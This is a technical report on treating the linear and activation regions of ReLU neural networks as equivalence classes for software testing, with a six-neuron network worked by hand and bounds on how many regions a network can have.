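# Linear Regions of ReLU Networks as Equivalence Classes for Testing

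## Equivalence classes in software testing and the regions of a ReLU network

A ReLU network is a neural network made of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass positive numbers on unchanged and output zero otherwise. It divides its input space into polyhedra, and within each one its output is an affine function of the input, meaning a linear function plus a constant. In equivalence partitioning, software testers also sort a program's possible inputs into classes, then test one member of each and treat the result as representative of the whole class. The resemblance suggests testing a ReLU network by finding its polyhedra and trying one input from each. Whether this can work depends on how many of the properties that make testers' classes useful also hold for the polyhedra.

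### Equivalence partitioning

Suppose the age field on an insurer's web form must accept applicants from 18 to 65 and reject everyone else. A tester can divide ages into three classes (below 18, 18 to 65, above 65) and test them with 10, 40 and 80. Programmers often write "greater than" where they mean "greater than or equal to", so the tester will probably add 17, 18, 65 and 66, which is called boundary value analysis. These seven tests represent every whole number a user could type.

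Safety engineers use the same idea. In DO-178C, the guideline for certifying airborne software, an equivalence class is a partition of a program's input domain such that a test of a representative value is "equivalent to a test of other values of the class". Cantone (2020), in *Equivalence Class Testing*, a report for the US Naval Air Warfare Center, corrects this wording by noting that the partition is the whole collection of non-overlapping classes that cover the input domain, and an equivalence class is one member. For road vehicles, ISO (2018) lists equivalence classes among the methods for deriving unit tests in ISO 26262-6, the software part of its functional safety standard. According to a note there, engineers can find the classes by dividing inputs and outputs so that each class has a representative test value. ISO recommends the method at ASIL A, the lowest of its four automotive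 safety integrity levels, and highly recommends it at ASIL B to D. According to ISTQB's *Certified Tester Automotive Software Tester Syllabus* (2025), the general understanding is that engineers must apply a highly recommended method but may omit a recommended one if they give a reason.

The technique saves work only if there are few classes. It also requires that the inputs in each class either all pass the test or all fail it. Wiesbrock and Großmann (2024), in *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems*, call this the uniformity hypothesis and illustrate it with a car's braking system. If a tester treats speeds from 30 to 80 km/h as one class, the hypothesis is that tests at 35 km/h and 72 km/h will have the same result.

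An equivalence class is a hypothesis, and a tester can be wrong about it. TMAP, a software testing method, gives the example of a dishonest programmer who adds a line granting a huge discount to customers with his own name. One input in an otherwise sound class now fails, and a tester who doesn't read the source code will find it only by luck. The evidence for the technique is also mixed. *Boundary Value Exploration for Software Analysis* (2020) reports that early studies questioned whether partitioning was better than random testing, while later ones found that boundary value analysis could detect more faults than either random testing or plain equivalence partitioning. Some of the benefit therefore comes from knowing where the boundaries should be.

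That knowledge comes from the requirements. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) describes each class as a set of inputs "intended to produce similar behaviour", and the intended behaviour can differ from what the code does. If the insurer's programmer forgot the upper age limit, the requirement would still yield a class above 65, and the test at 80 would expose the fault. Someone who derived the classes from the code would find only two, below 18 and from 18 up, because the limit of 65 is missing from it. They would test 10 and 40, and both tests would pass.

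Engineers sometimes derive equivalence classes from code when they lack a usable specification. De Luca, De Angelis and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Equivalence Classes from Legacy Undocumented Embedded Binaries for ISO 26262-Compliant Testing*, start from compiled automotive firmware whose specifications are missing or out of date. Their tool traces the possible execution paths of a function and merges those that have the same observable effect. One function in their study writes 1 when its input exceeds 1344, 2 when the input lies between 540 and 688, and 3 otherwise. This gives three classes, the last of which consists of two separate ranges. The classes only describe what the firmware does, so engineers still need a test oracle, a means of deciding whether an output is correct, to determine whether the function should write 3 for an input of 700. In a focus group, practitioners at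 the chip maker Micron Technology told De Luca and colleagues that the lack of precise expected outputs was one of their main difficulties.

### From layers of units to polyhedra

A unit in a neural network multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, then adds up the products and a constant called the bias. If the sum is z, a ReLU unit outputs max(0, z). Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues (2025), in *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory*, call a unit active when its output is positive and inactive when its output is zero. Units that take the same inputs form a layer, and each layer after the first takes the outputs of the layer before it. The last layer often outputs its sums without applying a ReLU. During training, an algorithm adjusts all the weights and biases until the network's outputs fit a collection of examples. The weights and biases then stay fixed.

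Collect the weights of layer k in a matrix Wₖ and its biases in a vector cₖ. A network with two ReLU layers and an output layer turns an input x into an output y in three steps:

h₁ = max(0, W₁x + c₁)

h₂ = max(0, W₂h₁ + c₂)

y = W₃h₂ + c₃

The maximum acts on each entry separately, and it is the only operation here that is not affine. Now run the network on one input and write down a 1 for each active unit and a 0 for each inactive one. This list is the activation pattern of the input. For every input with the same pattern, the maximum leaves the sums of the active units alone and replaces the others by zero. Multiplication by a diagonal matrix Dₖ, with the ones and zeros of layer k along its diagonal, has exactly the same effect. Substituting the first step into the second and the second into the third gives

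y = Ax + b, where A = W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁ and b = W₃D₂W₂D₁c₁ + W₃D₂c₂ + c₃.

A deeper network has longer products and more terms in b, and nothing else changes. The formula is exact.

The same substitution settles which inputs have the pattern. Once the pattern is fixed, the sum inside each unit i is itself an affine function of the input, say uᵢ·x + vᵢ, and the inputs in question form the set

P = { x : uᵢ·x + vᵢ > 0 for every active unit i, and uᵢ·x + vᵢ ≤ 0 for every inactive unit i }.

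Each inequality restricts the input to one side of a hyperplane. The inputs that satisfy all the inequalities form a convex polyhedron, which may be unbounded and may exclude some of its faces. For many patterns, no input satisfies all the inequalities, so the region is empty.

*Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam, 2018) includes a small network with a single input x and three units. Unit a outputs max(0, x), b outputs max(0, 1 − x), and c outputs max(0, 4a + 2b − 3). We take the output of c as the output of the network. Solving the inequalities gives five intervals of x.

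| Inputs | a | b | c | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x < −1/2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −2x − 1 |
| −1/2 ≤ x ≤ 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 < x ≤ 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/2 < x < 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2x − 1 |
| x ≥ 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4x − 3 |

In the fourth row, for instance, all three units are active, so c outputs 4x + 2(1 − x) − 3, which is 2x − 1. Three units have eight possible patterns, but three of these never occur. This is because a and b cannot both be inactive (x would have to be at most 0 and at least 1), and c is always active when b is inactive.

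Definitions of the polyhedra differ at the boundaries. Huchette and colleagues allow equality on both sides, so neighbours share a boundary. The output there is still well defined, because a ReLU network is continuous and the two formulas agree where they meet. Alexandr and Montúfar (2025), in *Constraining the outputs of ReLU neural networks*, make the inequality strict for active units only, as in the set P above, so the polyhedra are disjoint and fill the input space. A tester needs this second definition because it puts every input in exactly one class.

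### An equivalence relation that comes from the weights

The SWEN90006 lecture notes *Input Partitioning* present any program as a classifier of its inputs that computes one function on each class. This description is literally true of a ReLU network, though only loosely true of most software. Inputs with the same activation pattern form a class, and the network computes a single function Ax + b on that class.

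The classes are also equivalence classes in the mathematical sense. A relation is an equivalence relation if it is reflexive (everything is related to itself), symmetric (if s is related to t, then t is related to s) and transitive (if s is related to t and t to u, then s is related to u). Every such relation divides a set into non-overlapping classes that cover it. In *The Space Between*, Lewandowski, Heinzl and colleagues (2025) check that "has the same activation pattern as" meets all three conditions. Looser relations can fail to be transitive. In Cantone's example, numbers are related if they differ by at most 2, so 3 is related to 5 and 5 to 7, but 3 is not related to 7. For the same reason, "has a pattern that differs in at most one unit" does not in general partition the inputs of a network. Lewandowski and colleagues extend their relation to smoother activation functions such as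 GELU and Swish. It still produces equivalence classes, but the network is no longer affine inside them.

Cantone also proposes an equivalence relation for ordinary programs, in which two inputs are equivalent if they follow the same code path. A ReLU amounts to an if-statement (if z is positive, return z, otherwise return 0), so an activation pattern is a code path that records which branch the computation took at each ReLU. Cantone concludes that his classes are the ones DO-178C requires, since one would expect inputs on the same path to give the same test result. However, inputs on the same path can give different test results. For example, a program that returns 2x where the requirement asks for x + 2 has only one path, but it is correct only at x = 2. Likewise, inputs with the same activation pattern share a formula but not necessarily an output, so one may pass a test that another fails.

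The larger difference from the age field is where the classes come from. The insurer's three classes follow from a sentence about who may apply, so they would be the same for any program written to implement it. The polyhedra follow from W₁, c₁ and the network's other parameters. Training the same network again from a different random start will generally change both the weights and the polyhedra, even though the requirement is the same. The polyhedra resemble the classes that De Luca and colleagues recover from firmware in this way, and they share the weakness of the two-class age form: if the network did not learn a distinction that matters, there may be no boundary where that distinction lies.

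Testers may still want classes of this kind because the polyhedra exist even without a written specification. Wiesbrock and Großmann point out that developers turn to machine learning for tasks such as recognising objects in road scenes, where they can no longer write sufficiently comprehensive rules for what the system should do. Such requirements do not divide neatly into ranges.

### Six definitions of a region

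Researchers call these polyhedra "regions", but they define the term differently. In *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) found six definitions in common use.

| Count | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Activation region | All inputs that share one activation pattern |
| R2 | Proper activation region | An activation region with the full dimension of the input space |
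| R3 | Convex region | A piece in a division of the space into convex polyhedra, fitted face to face, with the function affine on each; R3 is the smallest number of pieces that suffices |
| R4 | Open connected region | A largest open connected set on which the function is affine |
| R5 | Closed connected region | A largest connected set on which the function is affine, boundary included |
| R6 | Affine region | A largest set on which the function is affine, connected or not |

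For every ReLU network, R6 ≤ R5 ≤ R4 ≤ R3 ≤ R2 ≤ R1, and Stargalla and colleagues show with examples that each inequality can be strict. A network with two units that output max(0, x) and max(0, −x) has R1 = 3 and R2 = 2, because both units are inactive at x = 0, which gives that point its own activation region. R6 is smaller than R5 for a function that is zero except for a bump, because the flat stretches on either side of the bump form one affine region but two connected regions.

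R5 can be smaller than R4 because a closed region may extend along a thin slice of its neighbour and join two pieces that would otherwise be separate. The function max(−y, min(0, −x)) has such a slice, although it joins no separate pieces. The function is zero on a quarter of the plane and equals −y on an adjoining part. Because −y is also zero along the positive x-axis, the closed zero region includes that line. The network that Stargalla and colleagues use to compute this function has 8 activation regions (6 of them proper), 4 convex regions, and 3 regions under each of the remaining definitions.

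R1 and R2 depend on how the network is built, while the other four depend only on the function it computes. For example, adding a unit whose output the next layer multiplies by zero can increase R1 and R2 without changing the network's output for any input.

Serra and colleagues define a linear region as the set of inputs with one activation pattern, and write that this agrees with the connected-set definition "except in a few degenerate cases". Their three-unit network suggests that the exceptions are less unusual than that. Its second and third intervals have different patterns but the same output, zero, because c is inactive on both sides of the point where a switches on. A slight change to the weights would not alter this. In a wide network, switching a unit on or off leaves the output function unchanged only if every path from that unit to the output is blocked or the effects cancel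 exactly, so such cases are probably rarer there. But Stargalla and colleagues report that inconsistent definitions have already caused confusion and minor flaws in published work.

From here on, *activation region* means the set of all inputs that share one activation pattern, and *linear region* means a largest connected set of inputs on which the network computes one affine function. Every activation region lies inside a linear region, and a linear region may contain several activation regions, much as one of De Luca and colleagues' classes may contain several execution paths. The three-unit network has five activation regions and four linear regions. Serra, Huchette, Lewandowski and their colleagues use *linear region* for what this report calls an activation region.

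## A six-neuron network worked by hand

Serra and colleagues also draw a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and three layers of two units each. It is small enough to find every region with pencil and paper, and it already shows where the analogy with equivalence classes breaks down. The six units, or neurons, output

a = max(0, −x₁ + x₂)

b = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 4)

c = max(0, −a − 3b + 4)

d = max(0, −3a − b + 4)

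e = max(0, c + 3d − 4)

f = max(0, 3c + d − 4)

Units a and b form the first layer, c and d the second, and e and f the third. The network outputs e + f.

### Counting the regions

Six units have 2⁶ = 64 conceivable activation patterns. It is easier to find which ones occur in coordinates that suit the first layer. Let p = x₂ − x₁ and q = x₁ + x₂ − 4, so that a = max(0, p) and b = max(0, q). Every input has its own pair (p, q), and straight lines stay straight, so the number of regions does not change.

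The lines p = 0 and q = 0 divide the plane into four quarters. In the quarter where a and b are both inactive, c and d each output 4, and e and f each output 12. No unit switches in this quarter, so it is a single region.

Where only a is active, c = max(0, 4 − p) and d = max(0, 4 − 3p). As p rises from zero, e switches off at 6/5, d at 4/3, f at 8/3 and c at 4, which divides this area into five strips. Where only b is active, the same holds with q in place of p, c and d swapped, and e and f swapped, which gives five more strips.

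The last quarter, where a and b are both active, takes more work. Unit c is active where p + 3q < 4 and d where 3p + q < 4. The two lines cross at p = q = 1 and make four cells:

- With c and d both active, e is active where 5p + 3q < 6 and f where 3p + 5q < 6. These lines cross inside the cell, at p = q = 3/4, and cut it into four regions.
- With only c active, e is always inactive, and the line 3p + 9q = 8, where f switches, cuts the cell in two.
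- With only d active, f is always inactive, and e switches along 9p + 3q = 8, which again gives two regions.
- With c and d both inactive, e and f are inactive too, so the cell is one region.

This quarter therefore has nine regions, and the whole plane has 1 + 5 + 5 + 9 = 20, the number that Serra and colleagues report. The last nine rows of the table are those with p > 0 and q > 0.

| Active units | Inputs | Output e + f |
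|---|---|---|
| c, d, e, f | p ≤ 0, q ≤ 0 | 24 |
| a, c, d, e, f | 0 < p < 6/5, q ≤ 0 | 24 − 16p |
| a, c, d, f | 6/5 ≤ p < 4/3, q ≤ 0 | 12 − 6p |
| a, c, f | 4/3 ≤ p < 8/3, q ≤ 0 | 8 − 3p |
| a, c | 8/3 ≤ p < 4, q ≤ 0 | 0 |
| a | p ≥ 4, q ≤ 0 | 0 |
| b, c, d, e, f | p ≤ 0, 0 < q < 6/5 | 24 − 16q |
| b, c, d, e | p ≤ 0, 6/5 ≤ q < 4/3 | 12 − 6q |
| b, d, e | p ≤ 0, 4/3 ≤ q < 8/3 | 8 − 3q |
| b, d | p ≤ 0, 8/3 ≤ q < 4 | 0 |
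| b | p ≤ 0, q ≥ 4 | 0 |
| a, b, c, d, e, f | 5p + 3q < 6, 3p + 5q < 6 | 24 − 16p − 16q |
| a, b, c, d, e | 5p + 3q < 6, 3p + 5q ≥ 6, p + 3q < 4 | 12 − 10p − 6q |
| a, b, c, d, f | 5p + 3q ≥ 6, 3p + 5q < 6, 3p + q < 4 | 12 − 6p − 10q |
| a, b, c, d | 5p + 3q ≥ 6, 3p + 5q ≥ 6, p + 3q < 4, 3p + q < 4 | 0 |
| a, b, c, f | 3p + q ≥ 4, 3p + 9q < 8 | 8 − 3p − 9q |
| a, b, c | 3p + q ≥ 4, 3p + 9q ≥ 8, p + 3q < 4 | 0 |
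| a, b, d, e | p + 3q ≥ 4, 9p + 3q < 8 | 8 − 9p − 3q |
| a, b, d | p + 3q ≥ 4, 9p + 3q ≥ 8, 3p + q < 4 | 0 |
| a, b | p + 3q ≥ 4, 3p + q ≥ 4 | 0 |

The other 44 patterns have no inputs. Fifteen of them can be ruled out immediately, because the other four units must be active when a and b are both inactive. The count also depends on how the units are arranged, which the next section covers. In *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks*, Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues (2020) cite the figure of 20 and then count the regions with two units in the first layer and four in the second. Their four quarters contain 1, 11, 5 and 5 regions, a total of 22.

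The border of a unit in a later layer is straight inside each region of the earlier layers and can bend where it passes from one region to another. Unit c's border, for example, is one bent line made of three pieces: x₂ − x₁ = 4 where b is inactive, x₁ + 2x₂ = 8 where a and b are both active, and x₁ + x₂ = 16/3 where a is inactive.

In eight of the 20 activation regions, e and f both output zero. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) gives an all-zero layer as its example of how neighbouring activation regions can have the same function. Stargalla and colleagues form linear regions by merging neighbouring activation regions that have the same affine function and share a border with one dimension fewer than the input space. In the plane, this border must be part of a line rather than a single point. Such borders connect all eight zero regions, so they merge into one linear region.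 The other twelve each have a different formula, so the network has 13 linear regions.

The merged region is not convex. The inputs (−1, 2) and (5, 2) both belong to it, but their midpoint, (2, 2), does not, because the output there is 24. Any method that computes with convex polyhedra therefore has to use the activation regions instead.

### Everything about one region

Take the region in the second row of the table, where every unit except b is active. In the original coordinates its six inequalities are

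a active: −x₁ + x₂ > 0

b inactive: x₁ + x₂ − 4 ≤ 0

c active: x₁ − x₂ + 4 > 0

d active: 3x₁ − 3x₂ + 4 > 0

e active: 10x₁ − 10x₂ + 12 > 0

f active: 6x₁ − 6x₂ + 12 > 0

The inequality for e already implies those for c, d and f. What remains is a strip 0 < x₂ − x₁ < 1.2 that ends at the line x₁ + x₂ = 4 and runs on for ever in the other direction. Inside it e = 12 + 10x₁ − 10x₂ and f = 12 + 6x₁ − 6x₂, so the output is

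e + f = 24 + 16x₁ − 16x₂.

A tester who cannot see the weights can still recover this formula. An affine function of two inputs has three coefficients, so its values at three points determine it if the points do not lie on one line. The network outputs 16 at (1, 1.5), 10.4 at (1, 1.85) and 8 at (0, 1). The first two points differ only in x₂, so the coefficient of x₂ is (10.4 − 16)/0.35 = −16. The output at (0, 1) then gives a constant of 24, and the output at (1, 1.5) gives x₁ a coefficient of 16. With d inputs, recovering the formula takes d + 1 tests.

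All the tests have to come from the same region, but someone without the weights cannot tell where the borders are. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation of Piecewise Linear Models Hidden behind APIs* (2019) therefore samples one more input than the equations need. If no single formula fits all of them, the method discards the sample and draws another near the input of interest. Suppose the extra input here is (1, 2.3), which lies just outside the strip. The formula predicts 3.2 but the network outputs 4.2, so the tester knows that a border lies between the inputs.

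Given the formula and the inequalities, we can find the range of outputs in the region by linear programming (LP), which maximises or minimises a linear function under linear inequalities. Computers solve such problems efficiently even with many variables. An LP solver needs inequalities that allow equality, so it includes the strip's edges. The maximum is 24, at x₂ − x₁ = 0, and the minimum is 4.8, at x₂ − x₁ = 1.2. Inside the strip, the output takes exactly the values strictly between these two.

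So we can work out what the network does at infinitely many inputs by running three tests or reading the weights. A tester can normally infer much less from a few runs of a program.

### One region, two verdicts

The network now acts as an alarm that sounds when e + f exceeds 12. It should sound whenever x₂ − x₁ is below 0.9 and not otherwise. The inputs (1, 1.5) and (1, 1.85) both lie in the strip, and both should trigger the alarm, since x₂ − x₁ is 0.5 for the first and 0.85 for the second. At (1, 1.5) the network outputs 16, so the alarm sounds and the test passes. At (1, 1.85) it outputs 10.4, so the alarm doesn't sound and the test fails.

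Equivalence partitioning needs each class to have a uniform verdict, all pass or all fail. Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, call such a class homogeneous and trace the failures of partition testing to classes that are not. The strip is not homogeneous, because its output falls steadily from 24 to 4.8 as x₂ − x₁ grows and passes 12 at 0.75. Between 0.75 and 0.9, the network fails to raise the alarm when it should. That slice is an eighth of the strip's width, so a tester who chose one input from the strip at random would have a seven in eight chance of seeing a pass.

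The strip's long edges are at 0 and 1.2, where units a and e switch. The value 0.75 comes from the alarm threshold and 0.9 comes from the requirement, and no ReLU in the network switches at either value.

Other regions also contain both passes and failures. The line e + f = 12 crosses three of the 20 regions and the line x₂ − x₁ = 0.9 crosses six. Two regions are crossed by both lines, so seven have mixed verdicts in total. Of the other thirteen, seven pass everywhere and six fail everywhere. One test per region would therefore be enough to show that this network is faulty, because any test in those six regions fails. But a pass in one of the seven mixed regions would not show whether the rest of that region passes, and the activation pattern does not indicate which regions are mixed.

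The alarm's threshold could also be counted as part of the network, as a seventh unit, max(0, e + f − 12). This would split three regions, bringing the total to 23, and the network's decision would be the same throughout each region. However, six of the 23 regions would still contain both inputs that pass and inputs that fail. For example, in the part of the strip where the seventh unit is inactive, inputs from 0.75 to 0.9 fail and inputs from 0.9 to 1.2 pass. The region borders cannot follow the requirement because it is not encoded in the network's weights.

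To get a uniform verdict a tester has to bring the requirement in. Hamlet and Taylor consider the cleanest way of doing so, which is to sort inputs both by the output the program gives and by the output the specification demands, and to intersect the two sorts of class. Every intersection then has a uniform verdict. In the strip there are three:

| x₂ − x₁ | Network | Requirement | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
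| above 0, below 0.75 | alarm | alarm | pass |
| from 0.75, below 0.9 | no alarm | alarm | fail |
| from 0.9, below 1.2 | no alarm | no alarm | pass |

But as Hamlet and Taylor point out, these perfect classes leave nothing to test. The program is correct exactly when every class with a mismatch is empty, so anyone who has drawn the second row of the table has already found the fault. An LP can find it without running the network. Minimising e + f subject to the strip's inequalities and x₂ − x₁ ≤ 0.9 gives 9.6, which is below the threshold of 12. Repeating such a check in every region proves or refutes the requirement for the whole network, and engineers have done this for small controllers. It works only when the requirement can be written as inequalities in the inputs and outputs. Otherwise the tester still needs an oracle, because a region describes exactly how the network behaves but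 not whether that behaviour is right.

Mixed regions also occur in networks whose weights are trained rather than picked by hand. Dingliwal, Pareek and Arora (2020), in *Finding Input Characterizations for Output Properties in ReLU Neural Networks*, trained a network with layers of 12 and 10 units to predict diabetes from nine measurements such as glucose level and blood pressure. Its training data fell into 127 of the 2²² conceivable patterns. For each of these 127 regions, they used a solver to check whether the network predicted the same class everywhere in the region. In 53 regions it did not. The solver checks every point of a region, and some of those points may be combinations of measurements that no patient has, so the figure could overstate how often real patients in one region get different predictions. The check also covers only the network's predictions, and a region with a constant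 prediction can still contain both healthy and diabetic patients.

Sudjianto and colleagues found that second kind of mixing in a network with four layers of 40 units, which they trained to tell apart points scattered around two concentric circles. The training points fell into 530 regions. The region with the most points held 62, 33 from one circle and 29 from the other, and each of the next four also held points from both. The correct answer therefore changes within these regions, and a single test cannot stand for the rest. About 85 per cent of the regions held points of only one class, but Sudjianto and colleagues describe these as small regions with few points. Some had only one point, so they could not have held both classes.

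### Region borders and decision boundaries

If faults gather at the edges of classes, a tester could apply boundary value analysis by placing inputs on either side of each region border. Chandrasekaran, White and Buttelmann (1983), in *Theoretical Foundations of Software Technology*, present a similar method called domain testing for programs whose branch conditions are linear. The inputs that follow one path through such a program typically form a convex polyhedron, as do the inputs in one linear region of a ReLU network. In two dimensions, the tester picks two points on each border and a third between them, a tiny distance off the border. If the program handles all three correctly, the border can be out of place by no more than that distance.

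The guarantee assumes, among other things, that the oracle is reliable and that an input which takes the wrong path gives a wrong output. Chandrasekaran and colleagues call exceptions to the second assumption coincidental correctness, and treat them as a nuisance that no path-based method can exclude.

In a ReLU network, coincidental correctness occurs at every region border, because the formulas on the two sides agree there. At the edge of our strip, x₂ − x₁ = 1.2, the strip's formula, 24 − 16p, and the neighbouring region's formula, 12 − 6p, both give 4.8. The network outputs 4.96 at 1.19 and 4.74 at 1.21, and it raises no alarm at any of the three points. In the age form, by contrast, 17 and 18 should produce opposite results. A region border also cannot be misplaced in the sense that domain testing is designed to detect. If both formulas are right, they agree only at 1.2, so moving the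 border would create a jump, which is impossible because the network's function is continuous.

These borders are useful for a different purpose, which is checking whether the output stays within fixed limits. If an affine function has a highest or lowest value on a polyhedron, it reaches that value on the border.

Grigsby and Lindsey (2020), in *On transversality of bent hyperplane arrangements and the topological expressiveness*, define two decision regions, one where the network's output is below a threshold t and one where it is above t. The alarm changes at the decision boundary between them. Here t is 12, and the boundary consists of three straight pieces. It follows x₂ − x₁ = 0.75 up to (1.625, 2.375), runs horizontally to (2.375, 2.375), then follows x₁ + x₂ = 4.75. Its two bends lie on the borders of b and a. In general, according to *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks*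 (2020), a decision boundary changes direction only where it meets a border from an earlier layer. Away from its bends, the boundary runs through the interior of regions.

Boundary tests do expose the fault on this line, and the first test is enough. For any input in the strip with x₂ − x₁ = 0.75, the output is exactly 12 and the network raises no alarm, although one is required.

Even so, a tester who followed only the network's decision boundary would miss part of the problem. Along the line x₁ + x₂ = 7, the requirement changes at x₂ − x₁ = 0.9, as it does everywhere else, but the network's output is far below 12 on both sides of that point, so there is no decision boundary nearby. Chandrasekaran and colleagues list this kind of fault, a condition that the program should contain and does not, among the inherent limits of path testing. The insurer's forgotten upper age limit was the same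 kind of fault, and the tester can find this one in the same way, by starting from the requirement and trying inputs with x₂ − x₁ at 0.89 and 0.91. The first one fails.

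## How many regions an architecture can have: constructed and random networks

The six-neuron network has 20 activation regions. The number in a larger network depends on its weights and its architecture, meaning the number of inputs and the number and widths of its layers. The architecture alone determines the maximum. Mathematicians have proved upper and lower bounds on that maximum, and have also found that networks with random weights usually have far fewer regions.

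### A single layer

A network with N units has at most 2^N activation regions, one for each conceivable activation pattern, as Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014) note in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*. This bound doesn't account for geometry, which can rule out some patterns. For example, two units that share a single scalar input switch at two points, which divide the line into three regions rather than the four the bound allows.

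In a network with one layer, each unit switches on a hyperplane. The number of regions is therefore the number of pieces into which n hyperplanes cut a space of d dimensions, where d is the number of inputs. Zaslavsky showed in 1975 that the maximum is

r(n, d) = C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d),

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s things out of n.

The formula comes from adding the hyperplanes one at a time. If a plane already contains five lines, they cross a sixth in at most five points and divide it into at most six pieces. Each piece splits one old region in two, so the sixth line adds at most six regions. Starting from one region, six lines therefore make at most 1 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 = 22 regions, which is r(6, 2). In d dimensions, the new hyperplane has d − 1 dimensions, and the old hyperplanes cut it into at most r(n − 1, d − 1) pieces. So r(n, d) = r(n − 1, d) +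 r(n − 1, d − 1), and the sum above satisfies this rule.

Hyperplanes create the maximum number of regions when they are in general position, which in the plane means that no two lines are parallel and no three meet in a point. Random weights almost always put the hyperplanes in general position, so nearly every one-layer network with n units has exactly r(n, d) regions. This number is close to n^d/d! when n is much larger than d. When there are at least as many inputs as units, it is 2^n, and every possible activation pattern occurs.

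### Folding the input

Deeper networks with few inputs can have far more regions. Montúfar and colleagues compare a layer to a fold in a sheet of paper. A layer that turns (x₁, x₂) into (|x₁|, |x₂|) folds the four quadrants of the plane onto one another, so any border that a later layer creates appears four times in the original plane, like a cut through folded paper.

With one input, the folded line looks like the teeth of a saw. Take three units and combine their outputs as

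s = max(0, x) − max(0, 2x − 2) + max(0, 2x − 4).

As x goes from 0 to 3, s rises from 0 to 1, falls back to 0 and rises to 1 again. The next layer's weights can include the additions and subtractions that form s, so s needs no extra units. If the three units of the second layer switch at s = 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, they divide each of the three slopes into four pieces, giving 12 regions between x = 0 and x = 3.

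To the left of 0 all three first-layer units are inactive, s stays at 0, and no later layer can divide that half of the line any further. Serra and colleagues avoid this waste by turning one unit around, so that it is active on the left of its switching point. Solving Serra and colleagues' equations for three units gives

t = 5 − max(0, 10.5x − 1.5) + max(0, 7x − 3) − max(0, 5 − 7x).

This function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1/7, falls to 0 at 3/7, rises to 1 at 5/7 and falls to 0 at x = 1. Three units thus produce four slopes, each spanning the full range between 0 and 1. If a second layer applies the same function to t, each slope divides into four and the network has 16 regions, whereas a single layer of six units on one input has at most 7.

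Sixteen is also the maximum number of regions for a network with one input and two layers of three units. Serra and colleagues prove that when a network has one input and at least three units in every layer, the maximum is exactly the product of (width + 1) over the layers.

| Layers of three units | Units in total | Most regions | One layer with as many units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
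| 2 | 6 | 16 | 7 |
| 3 | 9 | 64 | 10 |
| 10 | 30 | 1,048,576 | 31 |

For d inputs, Montúfar and colleagues divide each layer's units into d groups and let each group fold one input. With n units per layer, every input then has about n/d slopes, and the slopes of different inputs combine into a grid of (n/d)^d cells, all of which the layer maps onto the same unit cube. The next layer folds that cube again. The last layer doesn't fold. It cuts the cube with hyperplanes in general position, and every cell of the grid inherits the cuts. For L layers this guarantees at least

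(n/d)^(d(L − 1)) × r(n, d)

regions, with n/d rounded down. The number grows exponentially with the number of layers, but only polynomially with their width. Serra and colleagues' extra slope raises n/d to n/d + 1 whenever n is at least 3d.

### Upper bounds and the bottleneck effect

To bound the count from above, take one region that the earlier layers have produced. Inside it the next layer's borders are straight, so Zaslavsky's formula limits how many pieces that layer can make. Hinz and van de Geer (2018), in *A Framework for the construction of upper bounds*, set out this argument for a bound that Montúfar published in 2017, which is the product

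r(n₁, d₁) × r(n₂, d₂) × … × r(n_L, d_L).

Here n₁, n₂, … are the widths of the layers, and each d is the minimum of the number of network inputs and the widths of all earlier layers. Earlier widths matter because a layer with three units, for example, outputs only three numbers. Every later layer therefore divides a space of at most three dimensions, however many inputs the network has.

For the six-neuron network, the product is 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, no better than counting patterns. Serra and colleagues' Theorem 1 improves on it by also considering how many units are active. An inactive unit outputs zero throughout a region, so if only k units of a layer are active there, the region reaches the next layer with at most k dimensions. Later layers cannot restore the lost ones. The resulting bound is the sum of

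C(n₁, j₁) × C(n₂, j₂) × … × C(n_L, j_L)

over all whole numbers j₁, …, j_L such that each j lies between 0 and its own layer's width, and exceeds neither the number of inputs nor n_k − j_k for any earlier layer k. One can read j_k as the number of inactive units in layer k, which makes n_k − j_k the number of active ones.

On the six-neuron network, we can follow the sum quarter by quarter:

- Where both first-layer units are active, the second layer can make four cells: one with both of its units active, two with one active, and one with none. The third layer can cut these into at most 4, 3, 3 and 1 regions, a total of 11.
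- In each of the two quarters where one first-layer unit is active, the later layers receive a single varying number. The second layer cuts its range into at most three pieces, and the third cuts each piece into at most three, which makes 9.
- Where neither is active, nothing later can change, so there is 1 region.

This gives 11 + 9 + 9 + 1 = 30, against the actual 20.

A narrow layer near the input thus limits how many regions later layers can create, which Serra and colleagues call the bottleneck effect. For two layers with widths n₁ and n₂, and at least as many inputs as units in the wider layer, their bound simplifies to r(n₁ + n₂, n₁). With ten inputs and ten units, the bound is 1,013 if the first layer has eight units and the second has two, 638 if each has five, and 56 if the first has two and the second has eight. If the first layer has only one unit, all later borders are parallel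 in the input space. In deeper networks, however, moving a unit closer to the input can lower the bound. For four inputs, layers of 3, 2 and 1 units have a bound of 47, while layers of 4, 1 and 1 have a bound of 46.

The effect also reverses the advantage of depth when there are many inputs. With six or more inputs, a single layer of six units reaches all 64 patterns, while three layers of two units cannot exceed 30. Serra and colleagues prove more generally that if there are at least as many inputs as units, one layer can have more regions than the same units spread evenly over several.

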